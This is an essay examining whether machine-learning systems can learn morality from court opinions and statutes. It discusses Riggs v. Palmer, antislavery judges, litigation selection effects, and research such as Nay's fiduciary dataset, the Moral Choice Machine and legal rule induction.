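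Dworkin was arguing against H. L. A. Hart, the leading legal positivist of the time. According to a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, Hart thought that legal rules have limits and that judges need discretion in hard cases. Dworkin replied that the majority in *Riggs* had stayed within the law. The judges treated the principle as already binding on them, although no legislature had enacted it.

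The dispute affects what a machine could infer from the case. On Hart's view, Earl's opinion is mainly evidence of what a few judges thought right in 1889. On Dworkin's, the principle should also help explain decisions about insurance, fraud and much else, so a learner could test it against them. Dworkin's reading gained some support in 2014, when a New York court in *Matter of Edwards* described the principle as deeply rooted in the state's common law and traced it back to *Riggs*. Still, although *Riggs* was a hard case legally, hardly anyone needs a court to tell them that a murderer shouldn't inherit from his victim, so a learner would gain more from comparing the case with other decisions than from its result.

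### How the wrong side can win

Suppose a builder takes $20,000 from a widow for a new roof and never intends to do the work. She sues him and loses. The table gives six possible reasons she lost.

| Reason | What the court decided | What it did not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | She has not shown that her account is more likely than his. | Whether he cheated her |
| Excluded evidence | Without his confession to his lawyer, which the judge may not consider, her evidence is too weak. | Whether the confession was true |
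| Time limit | She sued a year too late. | Anything about his conduct |
| Jurisdiction | This court has no power over him. | Anything about his conduct |
| Deference on appeal | The trial judge's decision to believe him was not clearly mistaken. | Whether the appeal judges believe him |
| Binding precedent | A higher court has held that a clause like the one in his contract blocks such claims. | Whether the clause should block them |

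A machine that treated "claim dismissed" as "he did nothing wrong" would be mistaken in every row. The same act can also get opposite labels because the burden of proof differs between civil and criminal courts. If a judge thinks it 70 percent likely that the builder lied, the widow should win her civil suit, which requires only that her claim be more likely true than not, but a criminal court that was only 70 percent sure should acquit him.

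Most of these rules have moral reasons behind them. Time limits protect people from answering accusations after witnesses have died, and attorney-client privilege lets an accused person get honest advice. But these reasons concern how courts should treat people, so the resulting decisions are weak evidence of how builders should treat widows.

Gray's dissent cites a case from 1854. A man of 89 wanted to change his will to leave more to his daughter, but his son, who would have lost by the change, had the will and refused to hand it over. The judge upheld the unaltered will because the statute set out how to alter one, and a frustrated intention to do so did not count, however well proved. The ruling favored the son, but it was not an endorsement of what he did.

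In another New York case, *In re the Estate of Katz*, the judge concluded from the evidence that the court had to admit a 1952 will, then invoked the *Riggs* principle and the court's separate equitable power to defeat a fraud by the person who had offered the will. A dataset that recorded only whether the will was admitted would omit the judge's response to the fraud and count the case as a win for the person who committed it.

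A designer could remove cases that courts decided on procedural grounds, at least where the judge states the grounds. Cases decided on time limits or jurisdiction would be fairly easy to find. The effect of the burden of proof is harder to remove, because the burden applies in almost every dispute about facts. Removing every decision that followed a precedent would leave very little common law.

### The antislavery judges

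If the court had followed Gray's view of a judge's duty, Palmer's daughters would have lost a farm. In the decades before the American Civil War, judges who took the same view sent people back into slavery. The legal scholar Robert Cover studied these judges in *Justice Accused* (1975). *Justice Accused at 45* (Levinson and Graber, 2022) reassesses his book.

The Constitution required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and Congress passed Fugitive Slave Acts in 1793 and 1850 to enforce this. Under the second Act, a federal commissioner received $5 if he ruled for the alleged fugitive and $10 if he ruled for the slave-catcher. Cover wanted to know why judges who hated slavery enforced these laws. According to a review in VQR, he mainly analysed Joseph Story, John McLean, Lemuel Shaw and Joseph Swan, all avowed opponents of slavery.

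Story, a US Supreme Court justice, condemned the international slave trade at great length in 1822 while hearing a case as a circuit judge. He called it a breach of "all the moral duties" and wrote that it carried away at least 50,000 people a year. In 1842 he wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania*, which overturned the conviction of a slave-catcher who had taken a woman and her children out of a free state. He reasoned that the Union could not have been formed without the Constitution's clause on fugitive slaves. That year he told a friend that he had always opposed slavery but added, "I take my standard of duty as a judge from the Constitution."

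McLean, also a Supreme Court justice, dissented in *Prigg* because he disagreed with Story about what the Constitution required. He once told an Ohio jury that almost everyone who had examined slavery admitted that it was founded "in wrong, in oppression, in power against right". Yet in 1853 he enforced the 1850 Act in *Miller v. McQuerry*. He wrote that the people and their representatives could consider natural law and the principles of right when they made constitutions and statutes, but that judges had to look only to the law. Swan, of the Ohio Supreme Court, held in 1859 that the state could not free people jailed under federal law for rescuing a fugitive, and he lost his renomination because of the decision.

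Cover called the judges' problem the "moral-formal dilemma", a conflict between their moral values and faithfulness to a legal system. He thought it caused them psychological discomfort, which they reduced in three ways. They raised the stakes of obedience, as Story did when he connected the fugitive clause with the survival of the Union. They described the law as more mechanical than it was, so that they seemed to have no choice. And they placed the responsibility on others, as McLean did when he assigned it to the people and their representatives.

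In Waldron's reading, Cover's main complaint was that the judges were not inventive enough as lawyers and neglected legal sources that might have led to a different result. Waldron thinks Cover did not want them to ignore the law and follow their consciences, and that he accepted that a responsible person could have good moral reasons for deferring to statutes and constitutions. Waldron adds that modern readers tend to want judges to follow their consciences only when they share the judge's convictions, and few would want this of a judge who sincerely believed in racial segregation.

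A machine that learned from the results of the fugitive slave cases would conclude that returning people to slavery was right. Reading the opinions would help, but judges' remarks about their own views are hard to interpret. In *The Antelope* (1825), Chief Justice John Marshall distinguished the jurist's role from the moralist's. Marshall bought, owned and sold enslaved people, and Levinson and Graber see no sign that he felt any tension in slavery cases. So a judge who writes that morality is not the court's business may be ashamed of the result or comfortable with it.

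Cover's book doesn't show how often judges disagree with their own rulings, because he chose judges who had publicly opposed slavery. The fugitive slave clause they enforced was a compromise, which many Northerners accepted to secure a union with the South even though they thought it was wrong. A machine that treated the clause as evidence of those Northerners' moral judgment would mistake a concession for approval.

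### Do legal duties distort moral reasoning?

Legal duties may change the reasoning in an opinion even when no judge is troubled by the result. Waldron disputes the belief that judges reason better about morality than legislators do and so should have the final word on people's rights. He suspects that philosophers believe this because judges write as philosophers do, defining terms, taking issues in order and answering objections, while a legislature sounds like many people talking at once.

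Waldron argues that, under the surface, judges' reasoning is quite different from purely moral reasoning. A judge takes some premises from fundamental values and others from legal texts. A precedent can keep a judge from following a good moral argument to its conclusion. The weight a consideration gets depends partly on how often earlier courts relied on it, not only on its importance. Waldron calls the result a "mélange" in which moral and legal elements mix at every step. If he is right, a dataset builder who tried to extract purely moral passages from opinions would find few.

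His main example is abortion. The British House of Commons' 1966 debate on an abortion bill fills about a hundred pages of the official record. Members of both main parties spoke on both sides and argued directly about the rights, principles and practical problems involved. The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) runs to about fifty pages. A couple of paragraphs discuss the moral importance of reproductive rights, and a few more discuss the status of the fetus, mostly to show that people disagreed about it. Much of the rest reviews case law and history.

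Waldron doesn't blame the judges, because a judge decides in the name of a whole society and the parties can reasonably expect a decision that "keeps faith with how other people in this society have been treated". Legislators also act for the whole society, but they do so by putting many people's fresh moral arguments to a vote. This fits Nay's suggestion that a machine should learn values mainly from statutes and learn from cases how to apply them. It also suggests legislative debate as a source that Nay's division leaves out, since the moral arguments about abortion were in the debate and not in the statute that eventually followed.

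One objection is that moral philosophers work much as judges do. In what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts both general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. A judge does something similar with principles and precedents. Waldron answers that a philosopher can abandon any judgment that doesn't fit, whereas a judge can't drop an inconvenient precedent or rewrite a statute.

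Allan, in *The Moral Unity of Public Law*, probably gives the best reply. He denies that statutes and precedents have a fixed meaning that could interrupt a moral argument from outside, because judges need moral judgment to decide what a text or an earlier case means for the facts before them. A contrary precedent stops an argument only by showing that the judge may be about to treat two people differently without a moral justification. He concludes that legal reasoning is simply moral reasoning informed by history and political context.

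Waldron anticipated part of this. He grants that judges have moral reasons for deferring to precedent, such as protecting people's expectations and treating like cases alike, but thinks these reasons are so complicated that they almost form a separate domain. Allan considers this concession grudging, arguing that anyone who reasons on behalf of a whole society has to deal with that much complexity.

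Allan may well be right about what judges are doing, but his reply does not remove the difficulty for a machine. A judge who rules for a landlord only because an earlier court did has a moral reason, as Allan says, but that reason is consistency, not approval of the landlord. Allan also accepts that some precedents are mistakes, which judges should reject because they don't fit the principles that justify the rest. To learn from the law in the way he recommends, a machine would need moral judgment to identify those mistakes. Davis reached a similar conclusion about using law for moral guidance.

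Waldron returned to the subject in a reply to his critics, *Refining the question about judges' moral capacity* (2008). One critic had pointed out that people usually ask about judges' moral abilities only in common-law countries. Waldron answered that civil-law judges also reason morally, but that the form of their decisions conceals it. He argued that they would have to be more candid before anyone could assess how well they reason. A learner that compared opinions across the two traditions might therefore mistake a difference in writing style for a difference in moral concern.

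### Which disputes reach a judgment

A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when recorded cases are not a fair sample of all cases. In law, it begins before anyone hires a lawyer. A tenant who fears eviction may never complain about the damp, and a customer who loses $12 to a dishonest shop will probably go somewhere else. Such wrongs are common, but almost none appear in court records.

Most lawsuits then end in settlement. George Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained which ones don't. In the simplest version of their model, both sides have the same amount at stake, and they go to trial only if

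P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > C / J

P<sub>p</sub> and P<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. J is the sum the court would award, and C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial minus their combined cost of settling.

If a trial over a $100,000 claim would cost each side $15,000 and settling costs nothing, C / J is 0.3. If the plaintiff puts her chances of winning at 95 percent and the defendant puts them at 90 percent, she should accept anything above $80,000 and he should pay anything up to $105,000, so they settle. If she thinks her chances are 70 percent and he thinks they are 30 percent, she wants at least $55,000 and he will offer at most $45,000, so they go to court.

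Large disagreements between the two sides are most likely when a case is close. Suppose each case has a certain strength, the court rules for the plaintiff if that strength is above some standard, and each side estimates the strength with a small error. If the strength is far from the standard, both sides will predict the same winner despite their errors. Near the standard, a small error can lead them to predict different winners. The cases that reach trial are therefore mostly close ones. As the errors shrink, the tried cases cluster around the standard, with about half on each side, so the plaintiff's win rate approaches 50 percent.

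In this model, the win rate approaches 50 percent wherever the legal standard is set. If a legislature makes the law much more favorable to tenants, landlords will settle the cases they would now lose, and tenants will bring weaker claims they would once have dropped. Tenants could win about half of their trials before and after the change. A machine that used win rates to infer how a society regards tenants would miss the change.

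The general claim about selection has held up better than the 50 percent figure. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, report that empirical work has largely confirmed that litigated disputes are not a random sample. The newer models that have largely replaced Priest and Klein's also imply this, but most of them do not predict a 50 percent win rate. *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* notes that even in the original model the figure holds only as a limiting case, and that the predicted win rate also depends on the decision standard, the parties' uncertainty and whether one side has more at stake. The same paper estimated trial rates and win rates together and found that the model fitted four of six types of case. Chang and Hubbard, in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, say that earlier tests gave the model qualified support.

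The newer models assume that one side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose a surgeon knows whether she was careless, but the patient suing her doesn't, and he demands a moderate settlement. A careless surgeon pays because she expects to lose, while a careful one refuses and wins at trial. Most surgeons in the trial record would then be careful, even if most of those sued had been careless. If instead the patient knew and the surgeon made the offer, patients with strong claims would refuse it, and the record would overrepresent careless surgeons. Steven Shavell used a simple model of this kind in 1996 to show that any rate of plaintiff victory at trial is possible, as Gelbach (2016) recounts. A designer therefore can't correct for selection by assuming a true rate of 50 percent or any other number.

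Suppose that, of 1,000 disputes, 800 are clear and 200 are borderline, and that 2 percent of the clear disputes and 30 percent of the borderline ones reach judgment. Courts would then decide 16 clear disputes and 60 borderline ones, so borderline disputes would make up 20 percent of all disputes but about 79 percent of judgments.

| | Disputes | Share reaching judgment | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
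| Clear | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| Borderline | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 7.6% | 76 |

Borderline disputes make up 20 percent of all disputes but 60 of the 76 judgments, or 79 percent. If 95 percent of people agreed about who was right in a typical clear dispute, but only 55 percent in a typical borderline one, average agreement would be 87 percent across all the disputes and 63 percent across the judgments. A machine that learned from the judgments would greatly overestimate how divided its society is.

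A designer who knew the two rates could correct for this by counting each clear judgment 50 times and each borderline judgment three and a third times, which restores the original 800 clear and 200 borderline disputes. But court records don't include disputes that never reached court, so the designer would have to estimate the rates from other sources, and the corrected counts depend heavily on those estimates. If 5 percent of clear disputes reached judgment instead of 2, borderline disputes would make up 60 percent of the judgments.

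Disputes that are close in law often don't divide people morally, although the example also assumes that they do. Two drivers may both insist that their light was green. The case is close because nobody knows who is telling the truth, but everyone agrees that running a red light into traffic is wrong. Selecting for cases like this fills the record with uncertain facts and does less to exaggerate moral disagreement.

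Guilty pleas keep many criminal cases from going to trial, as settlements do in civil cases. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court reported that guilty pleas accounted for 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state convictions. Many of these pleas are bargains, which affect the labels a machine would learn from as well as which cases are tried. An armed robber may plead guilty to theft, so the record understates what he did. An innocent woman who faces ten years in prison, and thinks she has a one in five chance of being convicted, may accept an offer of six months, so the record shows her guilty of a crime she did not commit.

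Publication filters out still more cases. Trial judges often give only brief reasons, and the detailed opinions that lawyers study come mostly from appeals. The loser appeals only if it seems worth the money, and the appeal usually concerns a disputed point of law. US federal appeals courts also mark most of their decisions as unpublished, which generally means they are not binding precedent. Databases now include many of these, but the opinions are often short because the judges thought the answer obvious. That makes them useful for teaching a machine ethics, because the rest of the record lacks cases with obvious answers.

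### Vivid cases and general rules

A court that decides one dispute often announces a rule for many others. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Do Cases Make Bad Law?" (2006) that deciding a particular case puts a judge in a bad position to make rules, because she can easily assume that the parties in front of her are typical. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge how common something is by how readily examples come to mind, and the case a judge is deciding comes to mind readily. If a landlord has evicted a sick widow on Christmas Eve, a judge may write a rule about evictions that suits the widow but works badly for the thousands of ordinary tenancies it will also govern.

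Others think that concrete cases improve moral judgment. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whom Allan quotes, compares a judge's cases to "moral thought experiments" that come with the detail and personal involvement that moral insight needs. But Sadurski (2009), in a passage of *Rights and moral reasoning* that Allan also quotes, warns that people can become "prisoners" of their intuitive responses to particular cases, and of any prejudice those responses may contain.

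Moore and Schauer could both be right. Close attention to the widow may help a judge see that this landlord treated her badly, but not help the judge write a good rule about landlords. A learner would then do better to trust judges' conclusions about particular facts than the general rules they announce.

Later courts can correct a bad rule by distinguishing the cases it doesn't suit, but the correction depends on which cases come next. If ordinary tenancies rarely lead to litigation, judges may see only the more unusual evictions and never learn how the rule works in ordinary ones.

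### Wrongs that the law leaves alone

In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court decided a real case similar to the invented drowning case. John Bigan ran a strip mine with a deep trench that held eight to ten feet of water. Joseph Yania, who ran another mine, came to see him on business, jumped into the trench and drowned. His widow sued, alleging that Bigan had taunted her husband into jumping and then done nothing to save him.

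The court dismissed her claim without a trial, so it assumed her allegations were true. It held that Yania was a mentally competent adult who had chosen to jump, and that Bigan had no legal duty to rescue a man he had not put in danger. But it added that Bigan did have a moral duty to try, so the judges themselves did not think that conduct is morally permitted whenever it is lawful.

France and Germany, by contrast, make it a crime to leave a person in danger when one could safely help. This legal difference is not good evidence that Pennsylvanians care less about drowning men than Germans do. The survey participants mentioned earlier wanted to punish people for failing to act even where American law imposed no duty.

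Legislators can think something is wrong and still have good reasons not to forbid it. Suppose the law required bystanders to attempt a rescue. If forty people watched a man drown, prosecutors would have to charge all of them or choose a few. Courts would have to decide how much danger a rescuer must accept and whether a frightened person could really have thrown the rope. The penalty might change very few people's behavior, since most of those who can rescue someone safely already do. Some legislators believe criminal law should only stop people from harming others, whatever they think of those who stand by. Sometimes nobody in the legislature has considered the question.

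A court can uphold an explicit legal right without morally approving of how someone uses it. In the United States, the right to free speech can protect a man who jeers near a funeral. Judges who uphold that right may think his conduct vile but think it dangerous to let officials decide which speech to punish.

Lying is probably the largest gap in the record. The law punishes some lies, such as lies under oath, lies that cheat people out of money and lies to sell a dangerous product. It mostly ignores a man who lies to his wife about where he was last night, or to a friend about why he missed her wedding. To enforce a general ban, the police would have to investigate private conversations, and few people would want to live under such a law, even among those who think the lies are wrong. The judges in *Yania* had occasion to mention a moral duty because the widow could bring a claim, but the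 friend has nothing to sue for, so no judge will write an opinion about the lie she was told.

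## Turning statutes and opinions into training data

Most machine-learning methods need many examples in the same format, but court opinions have no standard format. A single opinion may describe a dispute, quote a dozen other cases, reject two arguments and accept part of another. Some researchers break opinions up and label each thing a person did, while others give a model the text without labels. This choice affects what a model can learn about morality, because it can't recover information that was left out when the opinions were turned into data.

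### Actions with a court's approval attached

In reinforcement learning, a system in some situation (the state) takes an action and receives a score (the reward). Over many rounds, it learns which actions earn higher scores. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) tried to put court opinions into this form. He chose cases about fiduciary duty, the duty of people such as trustees, company directors and investment advisers to act in someone else's interest.

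To show how such a duty might help, he imagines an artificial adviser told to maximise a client's chance of having a comfortable sum at retirement. It makes her rich on paper, but she can't sell the investments without destroying their value. Adding the instruction "serve as a fiduciary to me" might prevent this, if the machine could interpret the term correctly.

The legal database company Fastcase supplied more than 18,000 opinions from US federal district courts and state courts, dated 2018 to 2022, that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed the subject most. OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 then processed each opinion in pieces, because whole opinions were too long, and rewrote it as a series of steps. Each step contains a state, an action and a "legal reward", which labels the court's view of the action as positive, negative or unsure. Nay also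 had the model assess whether the steps contained useful information about fiduciary duties, and he dropped the opinions where it was not confident that they did. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps.

A positive reward means that, on a language model's reading, the judge thought the action was consistent with a fiduciary's duty, not that the judge admired it. The reward also doesn't reflect how serious a breach was, so a trustee who emptied a pension fund and one who sent out a statement two weeks late could both get "negative".

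Nay then showed models the state and the action and asked them to predict the reward. He tested them only on steps with a positive or negative reward, which were about equally common, so always predicting a positive reward would have scored about 50 percent. Text-davinci-003 scored 78 percent, its predecessor 73 percent, and a smaller model from 2020 only 27 percent. A model could score below 50 percent because it could also answer "unsure". Nay took the trend as a sign that models' understanding of legal standards would keep improving.

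The 78 percent score is hard to interpret because the same model wrote the labels, so the score partly measures the model's agreement with itself. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a lawyer who answered every question correctly would score 80 percent, and a model that repeated the labelling errors could score higher. Nay called the results provisional and planned to have paralegals check the data.

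The experiment tested only whether models could predict a label. He did not train an agent on these data, so the results don't show whether a machine that learned from the labels would look after someone's pension.

### The M&T Bank example

Nay's published example concerns the employee retirement plan of M&T Bank, a regional American bank. Employees sued, alleging that the plan put their savings into the bank's own funds and that these funds cost more and performed worse than others. Nay does not name the opinion, but several phrases in his example appear word for word in *In re M&T Bank Corporation ERISA Litigation*, a September 2018 order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York. The table compares the six steps in his data with what that court did.

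| Action in the data | Reward for M&T Bank | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed or removed members of the committee that ran the plan | Unsure | Held that this did not make the bank a fiduciary |
| Added six expensive, poorly performing funds | Negative | Dismissed the claim against the bank |
| Left employees in costlier mutual funds | Negative | Dismissed the claim against the bank |
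| Failed, with its board, to review the trustees' performance | Negative | Let the monitoring claim continue |
| Offered its own costlier funds instead of cheaper collective trusts | Negative | Dismissed the claim against the bank |
| Failed to monitor the plan's investments | Negative | Dismissed the claim against the bank |

In four of the five negative steps, the data record the court's disapproval of a defendant that had just won on that claim. The employees had argued that the bank was responsible because it chose the committee's members. The court replied that courts in its region do not accept this argument in pension cases, although some courts elsewhere do. The claim went ahead against other defendants. Castro-Pagan reports in *M&T Bank Workers Advance Suit Over In-House 401(k) Investments* that the judge refused to dismiss claims that the committee and its members had failed to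 seek the cheapest class of shares. Mealey's (2018), a legal news service, reports that the court dismissed the claims for breach of fiduciary duty against the company defendants and let the remaining claims continue.

The court had not decided that anyone did anything wrong, either. The defendants had asked it to dismiss the suit before trial, so the judge had to treat the allegations as true at that stage, as in *Yania v. Bigan*. PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Moves Forward Some Claims in M&T Bank Proprietary Funds Suit* reports that the judge let some claims proceed because the employees had alleged facts that, "if proved", would show an imprudent investment. The data omits that condition and presents the employees' description of the funds as expensive and poor as fact. The two sides later proposed a $20.85 million settlement, according to PLANSPONSOR's *M&T Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million to Settle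 Self-Dealing Suit*, so the courts may never have decided whether the allegations were true.

In the third step, the language model also combined two allegations that are separate in the order. The state is that the plan failed to use its bargaining power to get the cheapest class of shares. The action, leaving employees in costlier mutual funds, comes from the allegation that the plan should have offered collective trusts.

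The most useful moral reasoning in the order is outside the six steps. The defendants argued that the employees had sued too late, because if the funds' problems were obvious enough that the committee should have acted, the employees should have noticed them too. The judge answered that expecting more of the committee was not a double standard. The law holds people who manage other people's savings to a much higher standard than the savers themselves, because their roles differ. The judge also explained that a fiduciary's duty concerns how he reached a decision, not how the investment turned out. A machine trained on "added poorly performing funds: negative" might instead learn that an adviser is disloyal whenever the market falls.

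The wording of the steps also casts doubt on the 78 percent. Two of the actions contain the word "failed", and another mentions "expensive, poor-performing" funds. A model could predict a negative reward from these words without knowing what a fiduciary is. Nay's *Law Informs Code* mentions a standard remedy, adding examples that change the text as little as possible but reverse the correct label. Such an example could say that the bank offered the same expensive funds after an independent adviser compared them with the alternatives and found them safer. A model that had only learned to react to "expensive" would get that version wrong.

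Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Legal Rule Induction* that current models can take in several full-length cases at once, so opinions no longer have to be split into pieces, which removes one source of error. These models would probably also be better at matching each ruling to the right defendant. But they would still have to label each step positive, negative or unsure, and the right label for most of the M&T steps is "unsure", because no court had ruled on the conduct. Nay's test leaves out every step labelled "unsure", so accurate labelling would shrink his dataset, perhaps by a lot, since motions to dismiss are common.

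### Learning from text without labels

Self-supervised learning avoids these labels, so nobody has to decide what a case stands for. A program hides a word in a sentence such as "the trustee breached his duty of loyalty", the model predicts the word, and the program uses the original word to correct the model. After many millions of predictions, the model has learned a great deal about which words judges use together.

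Pile of Law (2022) is an open dataset of 256 gigabytes of legal text. It was built to test whether a model could learn standards about privacy and toxic language from law, which developers could then use to filter other training data. Courts constantly decide what information to withhold. A judge may let a woman suing over a sexual assault appear as "Jane Doe", for example, but will usually expect a company director to use his own name.

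Nay recounts that a model trained on Pile of Law ranked "Jane Doe" about three points higher than a standard model did in cases where the court had used a pseudonym. It also ranked the name slightly higher in other cases, but the gap in the pseudonym cases remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They concluded that training on legal text makes a model more likely to learn appropriate norms about pseudonyms.

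This result is modest but interesting, because the norm has some moral content and nobody labelled it. The model may not have learned the reason for the norm, only that "Jane Doe" tends to appear near words like "assault" and "minor". Such a model would handle ordinary cases well but could go wrong in a new kind of case, such as one involving a man whose employer had published his medical records.

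Toxic language is harder to handle, because a court that condemns racial harassment often quotes what the harasser said. A filter that removed every page containing a slur would also remove the condemnation. Without the filter, the model would be trained on the slurs, but at least alongside a judge's reasons for penalising the person who used them.

Nay proposes two questions for choosing which legal text to train on. The first is whether a text teaches a fact about the world, such as that Americans drive on the right, or a skill, such as applying a traffic statute to an unusual accident. The second is whether there is anything to learn. More data could show whether citizens care more about climate change or endangered species, but no amount of data will help a model guess a defendant's middle name. Both questions are sensible, but neither would separate moral rules from other rules. A model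 could learn every fact and skill in a statute on waste permits without learning anything about morality.

### The Moral Choice Machine

A model that has read a great deal of text might contain moral judgments that nobody put there deliberately. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, looked for them with a program called the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers took a question such as "Should I kill people?" and measured whether its list was closer to that of "Yes, you should" or that of "No, you should not". The score is

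bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

Here q is the question, a is the approving answer and b is the disapproving one. The cosine (cos) measures how similar two lists are and has a maximum of 1. If a question has a similarity of 0.55 to "yes" and 0.60 to "no", its score is −0.05, so the machine treats the action as something one shouldn't do. Schramowski and colleagues averaged the scores from ten forms of the question, including "Is it okay to...?" and "Is it polite to...?".

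Many of the results make sense. Greeting a friend scored 0.036 and killing people scored −0.047, while killing time scored slightly positive. Others are odd. Eating animal products scored worse than killing people, pursuing the truth scored among the worst actions on the list, and torturing prisoners scored as marginally acceptable.

One of the researchers' tests suggests that the scores went wrong because they reflect how pleasant the words are. "Harm people" scored −0.058, while "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.019, a positive score that counts as approval. People would think the second at least as bad. Scores based on pleasantness often agree with morality because people tend to describe bad acts in unpleasant words.

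The researchers then retrained the encoder on news from 1987, 1996–97 and 2008–09, on books from 1510 onwards, and on a collection that combined four religious works, including the Bible and the Quran, with the constitutions of 193 countries. Its judgments varied with the source. Becoming a good parent was the top action in the news of 1996–97, but by 2008–09 going to work and going to school had overtaken it. Going to church ranked 11th of 127 actions in the religious and constitutional texts and 94th in the news of 1987.

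The rankings contain too many absurdities to be read as a history of moral opinion. In the oldest books, torturing a friend ranked among the five best actions and drinking water among the five worst. Travelling to Germany came second in the religious and constitutional texts, although "travel" and "Germany" never appear near each other there, so a passage about such trips can't explain the rank. Killing people came 67th of 127 in those texts, well above "be moral" at 121st, although Schramowski and colleagues write that killing is rated extremely negative in every source.

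Because the researchers pooled the constitutions with the religious books, the experiment can't separate their effects. Constitutions would also be an unusual choice for teaching a machine ethics from law, since they mostly describe how institutions work and what governments may do, rather than how one person should treat another.

The method is now mainly of historical interest. A current language model can answer "Should I torture prisoners?" in words and give reasons, so a researcher doesn't have to infer its view from the distance between sentences. Training the same model on different sources and comparing the results is still a good idea, and would be worth repeating with statutes in one collection and judges' opinions in another.

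### Recognising a style of argument

The classifier that Mainali and colleagues applied to US circuit court opinions had a narrower task than the Moral Choice Machine. It was meant to recognise how a judge argues, not to assess whether the judge is right. It confused customs duties with moral duties because of how they built it.

For training, they took 14 philosophy papers tagged in an online archive as applied consequentialism and 11 tagged as applied deontology. They cut the text in each category into 100 pieces and counted phrases of up to three words, giving more weight to phrases common in one piece and rare in the others. A program then looked for the boundary that best separated the two categories. They added a third category, "other", from philosophy papers with neither tag, so that the program would not have to label every text as consequentialist or deontological.

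The program relied on many shortcuts. Some of its most useful clues came from the watermark of the university library that supplied the papers. Another was the word "fetus", because many of the papers were about medical ethics. Mainali and colleagues found these shortcuts by inspecting the highest-weighted phrases and removed them by hand.

The program's accuracy of over 90 percent is also weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers tested it on pieces it had not seen, but it had probably been trained on other pieces of the same papers. A program that had learned one philosopher's favourite phrases would do well on such a test. Repeating the test with different random divisions didn't fix this, because a random division would nearly always put pieces of the same paper in both the training and test sets. To find out whether the program recognised deontology, the researchers would have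 had to test it on whole papers left out of training or, better, on paragraphs from real opinions that people had labelled.

When Mainali and colleagues applied the program to the courts, it rated Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, as the most consequentialist judge, at 92.4 percent, and Jacob Trieber as the least, at 21.2 percent. They suspect that such rankings mostly reflect when each judge served, given the jump in the 1930s. The program also rated administrative law as more consequentialist and family law as more deontological, but that could just be a difference in vocabulary.

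Even a perfect version would not have learned right from wrong. It would have labelled both Joseph Story's condemnation of the slave trade and his defence of enforcing the fugitive slave law as deontological, because both appeal to duty. Such a tool would help a designer search a large collection for passages where judges argue about morality, but the designer would need another way to decide which of those arguments a machine should learn from.

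### Rules that several cases share

A single opinion is weak evidence of a general rule, so Fan and colleagues gave models sets of five to ten judgments from similar cases and asked what rules the cases had in common. Each rule had to state when it applies, what it permits, forbids or requires, and what the consequence is. It also had to apply to more than half of the cases in the set.

They used Chinese law because Chinese judgments cite the articles of the code they apply, which makes similar cases easy to group. From more than nine million civil and criminal cases, they collected sets of judgments that cited the same articles. They then removed the citations, so that a model would have to work out the rule instead of remembering the code. A language model prepared 5,121 sets for training, and legal researchers annotated another 216 for testing.

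The test contains explicit rules, which come from the code, and implicit rules, which are not in the code but which judges seem to follow. Fan and colleagues say that implicit rules can contain social morality and policy. That makes them more interesting for moral learning, but models were much worse at finding them. For some of the models, the table shows what percentage of each kind of rule they found and what percentage of the rules they proposed were correct.

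| Model and method | Explicit rules found | Implicit rules found | Proposed rules that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 56 | 28 | 72 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 42 | 14 | 81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked directly | 75 | 43 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3, asked directly | 66 | 48 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3, repeated search and checking | 85 | 65 | 57 |

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it proposed fewer wrong rules but missed more correct ones. In the last row, the model proposed rules, checked each against the cases and then searched for any it had missed. It found almost two-thirds of the implicit rules, but over 40 percent of its proposals were wrong. Fan and colleagues also trained small models on their data. These models improved by more than 76 percent on a measure that combines finding rules with avoiding wrong ones, and they outperformed larger commercial models.

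The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would presumably find more of the rules. But the design of the task limits what even a perfect model could find. Suppose that in a set of seven tenancy cases, five tenants simply failed to pay rent and two withheld it because the landlord had let the ceiling collapse. The exception for those two applies to fewer than half of the cases, so the task excludes it, though it may be the most morally informative thing in the set. Grouping cases by the articles they cite has a similar effect. The principle in *Riggs v. Palmer*, that nobody may profit from his own wrong, matters in disputes about wills, insurance and fraud. A model given one group of cases at a time would have trouble discovering that the same principle applies to all of them.

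### Prejudice in the record

Fan and colleagues' example of an implicit rule is that Chinese courts often sentence men more harshly than women for comparable offences, although no statute requires it. Their benchmark counts such a pattern as a rule if it holds in most of the cases. A model with a perfect score would therefore identify this pattern as a rule, along with any that come from the courts' mercy or fairness.

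Finding the pattern helps people detect unequal treatment, but a machine that learned it as a norm would treat people unequally. Judges' reasons offer one way to distinguish legitimate factors from prejudice. A judge who reduces a sentence because the thief returned the money will normally say so, and expects readers to approve. A judge is much less likely to write that a sentence is longer because the defendant is a man. So when a factor clearly affects outcomes but judges never cite it, a designer has some reason to suspect prejudice. The check would fail for periods when judges stated their prejudices openly and expected readers to agree.

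Prejudice can also enter the training data through wording that has no effect on the outcome of a case. Nay warns that many past legal actions reflect "institutionalized prejudices and partisan politics", citing Kathryn Stanchi's *The Rhetoric of Racism in the United States Supreme Court* (2021). A model that learns by predicting hidden words learns from every sentence in an opinion, including descriptions of the parties that no later court would treat as law.

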